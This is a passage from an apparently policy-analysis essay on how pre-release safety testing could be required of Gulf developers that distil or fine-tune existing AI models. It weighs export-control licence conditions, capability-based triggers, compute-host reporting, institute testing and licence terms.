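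A $5 million threshold is high for a student model. Distilling R1 into an existing 32-billion-parameter model takes about 900 chip-hours, or roughly $2,200 at $2.50 an hour, plus the cost of generating the answers. Only a follower that trained a large student from scratch would come near the threshold. A much lower threshold would cover students like DeepSeek's, but also thousands of university projects.

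### Conditions on American chips

The United States has more direct power over Gulf developers than the EU or California does, because it can withhold their chips. When the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it made them conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said its export-control office, BIS, would monitor compliance. The July 2026 exemption for the UAE also depends on who receives the chips. The public terms are meant to keep chips, and access to them, away from China and other unapproved users, and don't require developers to test the models they train. BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders cannot rule out a private testing requirement.

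When G42's exempt status comes up for renewal in April 2027, BIS could ask G42, in return for renewal, to test any model above a certain size and share the results with CAISI. This would reach developers that no American or European law covers.

It would also have serious weaknesses. A Gulf company would have to show its unreleased models to a government that promotes its American rivals. The company could avoid the condition by making its derived models on chips it already has, since fine-tuning and distillation need few chips. BIS would be adding a safety test to a system whose staff's expertise is in tracing hardware. Threatening to cut off chips over a poor safety test would also give Gulf buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

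### Ways to assign the duty

One proposal would base the duty to test on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute it took. A short set of cyber and biology tests would decide whether a developer had to do a full assessment. This would cover distilled students and small modifications of strong bases, which compute thresholds miss. But developers would have to run the first tests themselves, and those with the fewest qualified staff could fail to find a capability because they tested badly.

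The legal standard is also unclear. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. A company can check whether it has used 10²⁵ FLOP much more easily than whether its model poses systemic risk.

Followers could simplify the first step by comparing their model with a stronger one that an outside body has already assessed. For example, AISI has published cyber results for GLM-5.2, a model that beat K2 Horizon on most general tests. If K2 Horizon also scored lower on AISI's cyber tasks, the institute could reasonably do a shorter assessment of that risk. It could not infer a lower cyber score from the general tests, because hacking skill doesn't always follow general ability, as Kimi K3 showed.

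Another option is to require the compute host, the company that owns the data centre, to identify its customers and report large training runs. A host can easily notice a 10²⁵ run that fills 35,000 chips for two weeks, but it is unlikely to notice a distillation run that takes 256 chips for an afternoon. In Abu Dhabi the host and the developer can also belong to the same group, since G42 owns Core42. The duty would be more useful for the American companies that run data centres in the Gulf, because they have no stake in a local customer's model, but those customers could move their work to a state-owned host.

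Testing by a government institute would supply the staff that followers lack. AISI and CAISI have already tested open-weight models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the AI Act lets the Commission run its own evaluations. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. She argues that access alone is not enough, because companies still decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She suggests a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. For a derived model, a record of those choices could show whether the follower tested the derived model or relied on tests of the base model.

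The main problem with institutes is timing. To be useful, they have to see a follower's model before release, because the follower cannot recall its weights once it has published them. Neither AISI nor the Commission can demand this access from an Abu Dhabi developer that offers nothing in Europe. An Emirati institute could, but it would be part of the same state that owns the developer. Institutes also have limited capacity and good reasons to use it on the strongest models.

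Upstream developers could also use their licences to pass on safety conditions. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open-source model can keep its exemption from documentation even if its licence restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. A developer that required followers to test their models before release might lose the exemption, because that is a different kind of term. Moonshot has probably already lost it with Kimi K3, because its licence makes larger companies negotiate for permission and so does not count as open-source under the guidelines.

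A licence also depends on its owner to enforce it. A Chinese company would have to discover that a Gulf developer had skipped the tests and then sue a state-backed firm, possibly in that firm's home country. It would have little to gain from suing. Requiring tests would also lose the company users, because developers who found the requirement inconvenient could choose a model under Apache 2.0, which doesn't require tests. Criminals would ignore the licence.

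These obstacles are smaller if the follower wants the help. A Gulf developer could invite an outside institute to test each model a few weeks before release, publish the training compute it added, and ask the maker of the base model for its own test results. The maker might refuse. EU law requires the original provider of a high-risk AI system to help whoever takes over as provider after modifying it, but this duty applies only in the EU and only to those systems. The main drawback would be a few weeks' delay, which matters less to a developer already months behind the frontier than to a company trying to stay ahead.
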